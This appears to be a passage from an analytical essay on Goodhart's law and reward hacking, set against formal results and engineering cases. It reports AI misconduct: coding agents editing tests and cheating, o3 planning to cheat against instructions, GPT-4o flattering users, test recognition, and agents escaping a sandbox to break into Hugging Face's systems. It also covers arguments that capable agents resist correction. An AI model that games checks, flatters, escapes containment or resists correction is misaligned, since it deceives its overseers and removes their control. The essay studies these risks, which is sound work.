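Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's policies are deterministic. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.

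Stochastic policies make even the two-room proxy hackable. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, and another always cleans the kitchen. The first scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while the second scores 0 but is worth 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. This is because average reward is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each situation. Small changes to a stochastic policy can shift these frequencies in any direction. Outside these two cases, some small shift raises one sum and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not help, because they still allow such shifts. With a finite list of policies,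 however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

A hackable proxy may do no harm, because the definition requires only that a bad switch between policies exists, and training may never make that switch. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but training on dishes is very unlikely to find that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard too restrictive and proposes a definition based on correlation instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers only two policies, a reference policy and the one that is best under the corrected proxy, and proves that its method makes the proxy unhackable over that pair. Developers want to know whether training left the system worse than before, and comparing these two policies comes close to answering that.

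### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit part of the goal. In its model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, and each has a minimum value. An AI system optimises a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, as far as possible.

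If the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute a little, spend the freed resources on a counted attribute and get a higher score, so it would not have settled. The same effect occurred in the Texas City example, where the maintenance supervisor stopped working on process safety once bonuses depended on injuries.

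Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The goal is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0 and the feed starts with high diversity and well-being.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Goal |
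|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The feed improves until all four attributes equal 5, then deteriorates and ends up worse than it started. The last step adds only 0.1 to the proxy and lowers the goal by almost 2 points.

From a different starting point, the same optimisation can leave people better off. A neglected feed with all four attributes at 1 would rise from a total of 4 to the same 14.1, even though diversity and well-being fell to zero. The result also depends on how far an attribute can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can end up worse off by any amount if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and the trade-offs get steadily worse, for instance because each further gain in an attribute is worth less or takes more resources.

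The result depends on the attributes competing for resources. Passengers' protection in crash tests stagnated but did not fall, probably because carmakers could reinforce the driver's side without taking metal from the passenger's side. The result also assumes that the proxy never changes. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement are scarce and take few resources to raise, so they are the right attributes for the proxy to count until they pass 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can get steady improvement by repeatedly switching the proxy to the attributes then most worth raising, provided the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

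### Rare but very large errors

A proxy can also count the right things but measure them with error. When the error followed a bell curve, as in the first section's example, stricter selection always helped. Errors behave differently when their distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Under a bell curve, an error above six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one above three. If the chance of an error above x instead follows the power law 1/x³, doubling x makes such an error only eight times rarer, however large x already is.

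Suppose that half of a foundation's possible projects are good, with a quality of 1, and half are useless, with a quality of 0. A trial measures a project's quality plus an error that does not depend on that quality. The table compares a normally distributed error with one that follows this power law from 1 upwards. Both have a standard deviation of about 0.87.

| Projects the foundation keeps | Good ones, normal error | Good ones, power-law error |
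|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% |
| Top half | 72% | 88% |
| Top 10% | 90% | 78% |
| Top 1% | 97% | 65% |
| Top 0.1% | 99% | 57% |
| Top one in a million | 99.8% | 51% |

With the power-law error, mild selection works very well, but strict selection is hardly better than choosing at random. To score 100, a useless project needs an error of 100 and a good one needs 99, and under the power law these are almost equally likely. Under a bell curve, an error of 100 is so much less likely than one of 99 that nearly all the top projects are good.

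Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that both patterns hold generally when error and goal are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average goal value returns, as the threshold rises, to what it was with no selection. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value grows without limit.

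Kwa and colleagues also show that the KL penalty, which developers use to keep a model close to its starting point, can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose a chatbot has a one in 100 million chance of writing some nonsense string that the reward model scores at a million. If training raises that chance to one in 10,000, the average reward goes up by 100, but the answers are no more useful. The KL divergence is only about 0.0008, because the model behaves as before in nearly every answer. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist whenever the reward is heavy-tailed, but they think training would more likely move the model further from its starting point, which might improve the answers. The problem cannot arise if the reward has an upper limit.

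### Useless or harmful

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the correlation between goal and proxy among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation falls to about zero and strong if it becomes negative. Neither result alone shows what happens to the average goal value.

With normal errors, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases shrinks towards zero as selection becomes stricter, while the average value of the goal keeps rising. In the first section's example, the correlation between quality and trial result is 0.71 across all projects but only about 0.30 among the top 1% by trial result. Those projects have an average quality of 1.9, compared with 0 overall, so the trial result is still useful for selecting them even though it is poor at ranking them against each other.

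Selecting by a proxy can also help when the proxy is negatively correlated with the goal among the selected items. In the power-law example, among the projects that score at least 5, the useless ones average 7.5 and the good ones 7.0, so higher scores are now associated with useless projects. Yet 66% of these projects are good, compared with 50% of all projects. Raising the threshold further would give the foundation worse results than the current threshold, but it is still better off than if it had never run the trial.

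El-Mhamdi and Hoang find an intermediate case when the goal is limited to a fixed range and the error is exponential. Beyond a threshold, the average goal value stays constant, so further selection is useless but harmless. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the highest scores come mostly from options that really are outstanding, and the proxy becomes more reliable under selection.

For power-law errors and a goal with a fixed range, they estimate how strict a selector can safely be. If ρ is the original correlation between proxy and goal, the selector should keep at least a share of about

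√(1/ρ² − 1).

At a correlation of 0.9, this is nearly half of the options. At 0.99 it is 14%, and keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Few real proxies come close to that, so the type of error matters a great deal.

These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption and classifies outcomes mainly by what happens to the goal. It calls Goodhart's law benign if the correlation vanishes but the goal still reaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. "Strong" therefore describes a more serious outcome than it does in the 2024 paper.

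When goal and error are both normal and the goal varies more than the error, they find that the outcome is benign even if goal and error are correlated. In their other example, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is low. The average goal value among options scoring above m is roughly 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. At m = 10, that gives 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.001 for b = 4. The lighter tail therefore gives a worse result, the reverse of what happens when error and goal are independent. Predicting the outcome requires knowing how the error relates to the goal as well as how heavy its tail is.

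El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommendation system shows how such a relationship might arise. The proxy and the goal both measure a user's satisfaction by the same formula, but the proxy underestimates how much the content will change the user's tastes. Across 100,000 randomly generated algorithms, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score was 56,539. The researchers describe the example as suggestive, not as compelling evidence about real systems.

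### The geometry of rewards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) explains why optimising a proxy can first improve and then worsen performance on the goal, even without measurement error. Each policy is represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and the proxy and the goal are each a direction in that space. If the angle between them is below 90 degrees, optimising the proxy almost always helps at first. Eventually training reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it, which may lead away from the goal.

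In a simplified two-dimensional example, an AI helpdesk has 6 hours a day to solve customers' problems, which take 2 hours each, and send polite messages, which take 1. The company wants problems solved, but the proxy counts problems and messages equally, so the directions of the goal and the proxy are 45 degrees apart. Training starts with no problems solved and no messages sent, and increases both equally until the helpdesk solves 2 problems and sends 2 messages, which fills the day. After that, the proxy can rise only if the helpdesk solves fewer problems to send more messages, and training ends with 6 messages and no problems solved. If messages took 2 hours and problems took 1, the same proxy would lead to 6 solved problems, so harm depends on what the system can do as well as on the angle between proxy and goal.

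Karwowski and colleagues measured how common such falls are by sampling small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent crosses to reach a reward. They paired random goals with proxies that differed from them by varying amounts. Performance on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points, which they call common but not universal. The percentage depends on how they chose the environments and rewards, so it does not estimate how often such falls occur in commercial AI systems.

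They also derive a rule for when to stop training, which requires an upper limit θ on the angle between proxy and goal. A training step at an angle φ to the proxy cannot lower any goal within that limit if φ + θ is at most 90 degrees, so training should stop when the sum exceeds 90. At the helpdesk, θ is 45 degrees. The first stage follows the proxy exactly, so φ is 0. Once the day is full, φ becomes about 72 degrees, and training stops under the rule at 2 solved problems, before any harm.

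The rule would also stop there if problems took one hour and messages two, although continuing would have raised the goal from 2 to 6. A developer who knows only the angle cannot tell these cases apart, so guaranteeing against harm means giving up some possible gains. The developer must also know θ, which is difficult if nobody can write the goal down.

### Evaluations that cannot cover everything

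Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply to AI Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of an employee with several tasks. They assume that an output has N separate qualities, the evaluation covers only K of them, and the agent has limited effort. The agent behaves as if it gave a weight λ to the evaluation and 1 − λ to what its developer wants. Under these assumptions, it never puts more effort into the uncovered qualities than an ideal agent would, and typically puts in less. They therefore describe reward hacking as an equilibrium that developers cannot remove by fixing one fault at a time.

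The loss can still be small. Suppose an agent divides 100 units of effort between two equally important qualities, and e units of effort spent on either one produce √e units of that quality. The evaluation covers only one of them, and λ is 0.5. The agent spends 80 units on the covered quality and 20 on the other, where an ideal agent would spend 50 on each. Total quality is 13.4 instead of 14.1, a loss of 5%. With λ at 0.9, the split is 99 to 1 and the loss is 23%. The theorem compares the agent with an ideal one, so it does not imply that training against the evaluation made the agent worse than it would have been without training.

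Wang and Huang argue that the problem is larger for agents with more tools, because the number of possible interactions grows with the number of pairs. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality to check, 10 tools have 55 qualities and 100 tools have 5,050. Evaluators who can check five qualities per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. The SpecBench database whose features did not work together is a small example of this difficulty. But the calculation counts every interaction equally, and a developer who tests the important ones first may lose little by skipping the rest.

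They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would start putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate, but they have only a partial argument for this.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Falling short of an ideal can mean a loss of 5% or a disaster. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to identify when the result would be disastrous. They study objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions leading to them, and they define catastrophe by comparing two agents. The first acts without knowing anything about the world or its designer's wishes, so it is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. The second is very capable and fully optimises an objective unrelated to human wishes, so it could rearrange the world disastrously. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a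 safety threshold set between these two agents' levels of performance.

Their main theorem gives the least information, in bits, that a fixed objective must contain about the designer's wishes to keep a very capable agent above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D.

For each outcome, take the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over possible environments. Here p is the highest of these averages. D is a KL divergence that grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p appears because an agent may be unable to reach the first safe outcome on a list and so need others to fall back on.

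The size of the bound depends entirely on these values. Suppose p is one in a billion, the safety threshold is 0.5, and optimising an unrelated objective would achieve about 0.01. D is then about 2.3 bits, and the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is easily manageable. Marklund and colleagues arrive at prohibitive amounts of information by supposing that a single safe outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the agent might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

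The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, since someone who dislikes a blackout in March will also dislike one in April. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within known groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be very large, but they leave more realistic forms of generalisation to future work.

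Another of their theorems, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. However little information a proxy may contain, some proxy, optimised by some limited amount, will beat an uninformed policy, as long as the uninformed policies are not all equally good. This fits the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models, but it does not specify where a developer should stop optimising.

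The same researchers propose a more general scale in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). Its upper mark is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and its lower mark is the value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that breaks a vase falls slightly below the upper mark, so it does harm without causing a catastrophe. The closer an agent comes to the lower mark, the more of what people had achieved it has undone. The "catastrophic Goodhart" of Kwa and colleagues is much milder, because in their theorems performance on the true goal only returns to the starting model's level.

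### Which assumptions hold for real systems

Nobody has established which of these models describes a commercial AI system. Each result depends on facts that developers rarely know, such as whether improving the measured qualities worsens the omitted ones, or whether the proxy's large errors occur mostly in bad answers.

Kwa and colleagues made one of the few attempts to measure the tail of a distribution of reward model scores. They used two open reward models to score random strings and 16,000 passages written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, although one from random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extreme scores and found none that scored high enough to make the nonsense-string trick worthwhile.

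This is mild evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but the researchers measured the reward and not the error (the difference between the reward and the goal). Measuring the error would require a trustworthy judgement of every answer, and a developer who could easily get such judgements would not need the proxy. Rare errors are also hard to find by sampling. If one answer in a million has a huge error, a sample of 30,000 has only a 3% chance of containing one, while a training run that searches for high scores may find one. Kwa and colleagues think that real errors are probably not independent of the goal, so even a well-measured tail would not be enough to predict the outcome.

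Developers can avoid part of this uncertainty by capping the reward, which makes extreme scores impossible. But a cap does not help with qualities the proxy leaves out. In the content-feed example, the proxy could never exceed 14.1, and the feed still ended up worse than it began.

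## What the cases share, and whether advanced AI should be expected to follow them

Nobody knows which of these formal models fits a real AI system, so how proxies have worked in practice matters too. The table compares the six cases.

| Case | Goal | Proxy | Who optimised it | How proxy and goal came apart | Deception | How people found the gap | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City refinery | No explosions or injuries | Injury rate | BP's managers | Effort moved to cost and injury targets | Little, though some incidents went unreported | A fatal explosion | Direct indicators of leaks and overdue maintenance |
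| Crash tests | Fewer deaths on the road | Driver-side rating | Carmakers | Makers strengthened the side that IIHS tested | None | IIHS crashed the other side | A passenger-side rating |
| Diesel cars | Clean exhaust on every road | Laboratory emissions | Volkswagen | Software recognised the test | Deliberate | Researchers measured emissions on the road | Road tests and unannounced checks |
| Nimrod aircraft | No neglected hazards | An approved safety case | BAE Systems and the project team | Reviewers approved reports they had not read | BAE Systems hid how many hazards it had left open | A fatal fire | A new regulator and named officers responsible for risk |
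| Chatbots | Helpful, accurate answers | Human approval | A training algorithm | Raters and reward models favoured some bad answers | None needed | Users noticed the flattery | Return to an older version, and new tests |
| Coding agents | Software that works | Passing tests | A training algorithm and the agents themselves | The tests covered only part of the job | In some runs | Hidden tests and records of runs | Repaired tests, monitors and clearer instructions |

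The failures came mostly from what each measure left out, rather than from inaccurate figures. BP counted its injuries roughly correctly, and Volkswagen's cars did have low emissions when tested on rollers, so measuring the same things more precisely would have changed little.

People found each gap through an event or test that the optimiser had not prepared for. At BP and the RAF, the event was a fatal accident. Two other groups found gaps deliberately and with far less harm: IIHS by crashing the other side of a car, and the West Virginia team by driving on ordinary roads.

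The word "gaming" obscures how much the cases differ. Volkswagen deceived regulators for years, but the carmakers that strengthened the driver's side deceived nobody, and IIHS encouraged them. Optimisation pressure was very low for the Nimrod safety case and very high in chatbot training. The effect on the goal also varied. Process safety at Texas City got worse, while drivers became safer and chatbots became useful despite their flattery.

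Most of these six cases are well known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often proxies fail. They also don't show whether a proxy that people visibly game does more harm than good. A target for English hospitals provides an unusually good test of that question.

### England's four-hour target

From December 2004, public hospitals in England had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the figure to 95% in November 2010. Managers who kept missing the target risked losing their jobs. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week also paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who stayed too long, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient.

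*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) studied 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The number of patients leaving the department rose sharply just before the four-hour limit, and so did the share admitted to a ward. Doctors also shifted their attention from some newly arrived patients to those close to the limit. Staff seem to have rarely falsified times. Frequent invention would have made some final digits appear too often in the records, and the pattern of digits suggested that fewer than 1% of the times were wrong.

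The target applied to every hospital at once, and no systematic records of waiting times existed from before it, so the researchers had no comparison group. Instead, they estimated its effect from the spike itself. They fitted a smooth curve to the waits of patients who left within three hours or after more than six hours and forty minutes, and used it to estimate how many patients would have left at each point in between without the deadline. By this estimate, the target shortened the average wait in that range by 21 minutes, and patients whom it moved from after the deadline to before it left 59 minutes sooner.

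Measuring the effect on treatment takes another step, because the deadline also changes which patients leave in the fourth hour. Suppose that without a deadline 30% of the patients leaving in that hour would go to a ward, compared with 45% of those leaving later. If the deadline moves later patients forward until they make up a third of the fourth-hour group, the expected share is

2/3 × 30% + 1/3 × 45% = 35%.

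If hospitals actually admit 40%, the other 5 points are the deadline's effect on doctors' decisions.

With the real data, Gruber and colleagues found that the target raised the chance of admission by 4.6 percentage points. The extra patients received no significant treatment on the wards, so many of these admissions were probably made just to meet the target. They still raised the government's costs by about 5%. But deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, and deaths within a year fell by 3%.

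Shorter waits seem to explain the lower mortality better than the extra admissions do. Among 36 diagnosis groups, the more serious ones had larger reductions in waiting times and deaths, but no larger increase in admissions. On days when the wards were crowded, the target produced fewer extra admissions but about the same reduction in deaths. Later evidence also suggests long waits are dangerous. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports on a study of more than 5 million patients in England, which found one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for admission.

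The estimate depends on assumptions that nobody can fully check. One is that the patients the target moved forward resembled those who still waited more than four hours. The patients moved forward had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the true benefit larger than the estimate. Another is that the deadline did not affect patients who left within three hours. The study compares keeping the deadline with removing it from hospitals that had already reorganised to meet it, so it does not measure the effect of the whole policy since 2004.

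### The same target at Mid Staffordshire

At one hospital trust, the target contributed to very poor care. The Healthcare Commission's *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009) found that managers moved doctors from seriously ill patients to people with minor complaints so fewer patients would exceed the four-hour limit. Staff also moved patients to a unit where nobody was assigned to watch them, to "stop the clock". Between 2005 and 2008, deaths among adults admitted as emergencies were 27% to 45% higher than expected.

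The target was one of several causes. The emergency department had too few doctors and nurses, and receptionists without clinical training made the first assessment of patients. *Independent Inquiry into care provided by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (Francis, 2010) describes a financial crisis in 2006–07 that led the trust to look for £10 million in savings and cut staff, although a later review showed that it had too few nurses even before the cuts. Staff feared losing their jobs for missing targets, and Francis found persuasive evidence that some people had tried to fabricate records. When figures showed a high death rate, the trust put much of its effort into checking whether poor record-keeping explained it.

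These findings are compatible with the national study. It found an average benefit across 184 departments, so a few of them could still have seen serious harm, and it covers a later period, when the target was less strict. Staffing probably mattered too. A department with spare capacity can meet a deadline by treating people sooner, while one without it has to move patients around or neglect some of them. At Mid Staffordshire, seriously ill patients received less attention, but nationally, waits fell most for serious conditions.

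Health Policy Insight reported that in June 2010 the health secretary, Andrew Lansley, cited Mid Staffordshire when he announced a plan to scrap the target "as it currently stands". The government relaxed it instead. If Gruber and colleagues are right, simply removing the deadline would have led to more deaths, though it would also have ended the gaming.

Establishing net harm therefore requires a separate measure of the goal, not just visible gaming. In this case, that measure came from linking hospital visits to death records. Similarly, a coding agent that cheats in 4% of runs may still be far more useful than one whose developer never trained it on tests, and the cheating rate alone is not enough to determine which is better.

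### Reasons to expect the same or worse from AI

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) makes the most general case for expecting trouble. It argues that anyone pursuing a complex goal has to use a proxy, because people cannot observe such a goal directly or foresee every consequence of an action, and they need some way to rank options to choose between them consistently.

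They propose that pressure towards proxy failure arises under two conditions: the proxy must have consequences, such as a reward or selection, for whoever produces it, and there must be ways to raise it that do not depend on reaching the goal. Some actions then help only the goal, some only the proxy, and some both. Rewarding the proxy favours whichever actions raise it with the least effort. In Hanoi in 1902, the French colonial government paid a bounty for rats' tails as part of a campaign against plague. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some residents bred rats for the money.

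A measure can stop tracking its goal without anyone intending to game it. John and colleagues apply the same analysis to addiction. The brain uses dopamine as a rough signal of value when it allocates attention and effort, so a drug that directly raises dopamine strengthens the habit of taking it, even if it harms the person. AI training meets both conditions for this kind of failure, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well and most tasks offer ways to score well without doing the job.

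Their claim is weaker than "inherent risk" might suggest. They use "failure" for any divergence between proxy and goal, so England's four-hour target would count as a failure, even though it was a success by the stricter definition in the first section. They also say that the pressure does not guarantee failure. They suggest that more complex systems offer more shortcuts, but say this idea still needs rigorous testing.

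The pressure is weaker when whoever sets the proxy must also survive some form of selection. One of the paper's authors told the University of Bonn (2023) that a firm whose performance indicators led it to make unusable products would not survive in a competitive market. AI developers also compete, so they have a reason to fix faults that customers notice and dislike. Competition helps less with faults that customers can't see or that they like. Volkswagen's customers could not see how much NOx their cars emitted, and users seemed to like the flattering version of GPT-4o in OpenAI's first tests.

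AI may also lack the many unstated assumptions people share about what others would accept. These assumptions limit how far people go to meet a target. A supervisor with a bonus for a low injury rate would not propose closing the refinery for good, even though that would prevent injuries there. The system in the boat race had no such assumptions, so nothing kept it from circling in a burning boat. Training also searches through far more options than a supervisor could, so it is more likely to find one that violates an assumption nobody thought to state.

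In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further and argue that continued optimisation of general-purpose AI is likely to end in a loss of control. Their argument has four main steps.

- **Training never fully achieves its objective.** The model is too small to represent the ideal behaviour exactly, the training data is a limited sample, and training stops before finding the best possible settings. For example, a model that learned to recognise insects from photographs taken in nature may rely on the leaves behind them and fail when the background is different.
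- **The objective itself is wrong.** Human preferences are vague and depend on context, so nobody can turn them into a complete formula.
- **Nobody can tell in advance when optimisation will become harmful.** Whether it does depends partly on how large the rare errors are, and measuring those errors would require the formula that nobody has.
- **A capable agent will tend to resist correction.** Staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any objective, so training that rewards success may favour agents that avoid human control.

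They conclude that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise such systems.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but they do not establish the conclusion, because a model that misses its objective slightly can still be safe and useful. The third step is weaker. Maier and colleagues treat serious harm as a plausible default because an objective leaves out many of the things people care about, and the error can grow in any of them. This gives a reason to expect large errors, but it does not show that the turning point is near or that quality falls steeply after it. Developers also do not always have to predict the turning point. If they can test quality during training, they can stop once it starts to decline, even if the proxy is still rising.

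Their best reply is that stopping late may be too late. In all the engineering cases, people were still able to respond. IIHS has revised its tests repeatedly over three decades, and the oil industry published its standard for safety indicators five years after the Texas City explosion. People could not make such corrections to a system that was no longer under their control. The strength of this reply depends mainly on the fourth step, since developers can try again if an agent does not resist correction.

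### Reasons the comparison may mislead

The people and companies in the engineering cases had interests that predated the measures. BP's managers wanted bonuses, Volkswagen wanted to sell cheaper and more convenient cars, and BAE Systems wanted to deliver its reports on time. A newly created model has no salary, career or shareholders, and its developers shape the goals it develops. If interests like these explain most of the gaming, the engineering cases may make AI look more dangerous than it is.

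But the boat race shows that a system can exploit a proxy without any such interest. Interests add persistence and concealment. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled its cars for an ineffective update because it had something to protect. The important question is therefore whether training can give a model something that works like an interest, such as a lasting tendency to seek high scores.

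Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people too readily assume advanced AI will optimize for reward. The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In Turner's example, an agent earns reward each time it eats pizza, and later chooses between pizza with no reward and reward with no pizza. A reward optimizer would take the reward.

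Most training does not obviously produce an agent that seeks reward for its own sake. If an agent earned reward only by eating pizza, training strengthened its tendency to eat pizza. It did not reinforce a preference for the reward itself, and the agent may not even represent the reward. By this reasoning, it is a mistake to assume that the agent's goal is the reward used to train it.

In 2023 Turner added that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly and do not have it plan ahead using a model of its environment. The writer gwern disagrees more broadly, arguing that many reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a post about their dispute, asks for proofs or experiments showing which algorithms optimise reward.

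Even if Turner is right, reward hacking would continue. When a coding agent earns reward by editing a test, training strengthens the tendency to edit tests, whether or not the agent cares about reward. But the forecast for new situations would change. An agent with a habit of editing tests will do damage mainly where it finds tests to edit, whereas an agent that wanted reward itself would have a reason to seize control of the scoring or to stop its developers from changing it.

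Language models also differ from the boat-racing system because they learn from a very large amount of human writing. They can usually explain what a user means by an instruction, including much that the user left unsaid, so they have some of the shared background that earlier systems lacked. Recent results are also mildly encouraging. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, and the best models of late 2026 cheat in only a few per cent of Gray Swan's scenarios. These results suggest that greater ability does not always make gaming worse, although some of those models may recognise the tests.

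### Accidents without a broken part

Both sides of this argument concentrate on the model and its objective, but system safety engineers think that this leaves out most of what causes accidents. Nancy Leveson, whose criticism of safety cases came up in connection with the Nimrod, is a leading figure in the field, and *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her work to AI. One lesson is that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety", because accidents can result from how parts interact even when each part works as specified.

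A fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016 illustrates this. The car's Autopilot did not brake for a truck crossing the road. According to the American investigators Dobbe quotes, the system could not identify such a truck, and its design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. In its guidance, Tesla told drivers to stay alert. The danger came from combining a system that could not identify the truck with a driver who had come to rely on it.

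Dobbe writes that any controller, human or automatic, needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the situation, and a model of how the process behaves. This helps explain Texas City. The operators could have drained the tower, but their instruments showed it nearly empty. Senior executives also had trouble observing the situation, since they could learn almost nothing about the condition of the plant from the injury rate. A better statement of the goal would not have helped either group much.

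In the Netherlands, tax authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud over childcare benefits, with the help of a system that classified people by risk. Many families lost their homes or fell deep into debt. Dobbe argues that the designers should have considered what a false accusation does to a family. Doing so would have pointed to safeguards outside the algorithm, such as an effective way to challenge a decision.

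Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, extend the argument to current AI safety research. AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy. They regard good benchmark results and alignment as properties of a component, which are necessary but cannot establish that a whole system is safe. When Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety. The airliner's version had important differences that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

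Texas City strongly supports this view, because BP could have replaced the injury rate with an excellent measure of process safety and still had too little money for repairs. But some other evidence shows how much an objective can matter. Kroll and colleagues themselves describe an American health-care model that used the cost of patients' past care as a proxy for how ill they were. Less is spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been looking for bias but did not notice that their proxy had introduced it. A better proxy would have addressed that problem directly.

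The system view is also harder to apply if a component can work around the controls. Unlike a pressure valve, a coding agent may do this, for example by searching a computer for the answers to its test. Whether permissions, monitors and human review are adequate then depends on what the model tends to do. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems, both the agents' behaviour and weak barriers contributed.

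Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of risk "from AI" as such, and think speculation about future systems distracts from harm in existing ones. They would therefore disagree with Maier and colleagues about what to study, but both groups deny that a better objective would be enough to make AI safe.

### What the disagreement turns on

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that proxies for human wishes will be imperfect. How much harm to expect depends largely on what trained systems pursue, what they do with their understanding of people's intentions, and how soon errors become visible.

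Turner's definition suggests a direct test of whether a model pursues its score, which is to let it choose between the score and the task. Two experiments described earlier come close to this test, but their results differ. OpenAI's Astra model lost all five chess games after a file ruled out using a chess engine, although the prompt said that only a win would count. Its predecessor o3 planned to cheat in most runs of one METR task, even when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. Neither result is decisive, because a finished model receives no reward. o3 may have been following a habit from training, and Astra may have treated the rule as a condition of success. Still, Astra's behaviour is hard to explain if training always produces a system that pursues a high score above everything else.

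The evidence is clearer that understanding people's intentions often does not lead a model to act on them. When METR asked o3 whether its plan matched what the user wanted, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. Volkswagen also understood the purpose of the emissions rules it evaded. Even the same model can behave differently in different settings. Claude Opus 5.5 resisted cheating in Vaid's experiments but often cheated on the Goodhart Labs benchmark. Understanding makes good behaviour possible, but training and circumstances seem to determine whether it happens. The optimists are right that newer models can understand intentions in a way the boat-racing system could not, but that ability alone is weak grounds for trusting them.

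Evidence on how soon errors appear is mixed. Volkswagen's software went undetected for more than five years, and the Nimrod flew with its full combination of hazards for about 17 years. GPT-4o's flattery became obvious within two days because hundreds of millions of people were using it. Wide use is good at exposing faults that annoy people or look strange, but much less effective at exposing faults that users like or cannot see. A milder tendency to side with the user has persisted in every model Conlon and Schwardmann tested. Test recognition makes the problem worse because it can hide a fault from the people looking for it.

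Early signs also have to reach somebody who will act on them. Kroll and colleagues point out that in many disasters people knew of the hazards beforehand, but organisational or financial pressures kept them from acting. A month before the Texas City explosion, BP's executives saw the survey in which workers there described their fear of a catastrophe. OpenAI's testers said the new GPT-4o felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway. OpenAI could withdraw the model within days, so the delay did relatively little harm. A similar delay would be far more dangerous with a system that could resist being withdrawn, and no experiment so far has shown how likely such a system is.

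## Specifying AI objectives when the measure is known to be imperfect

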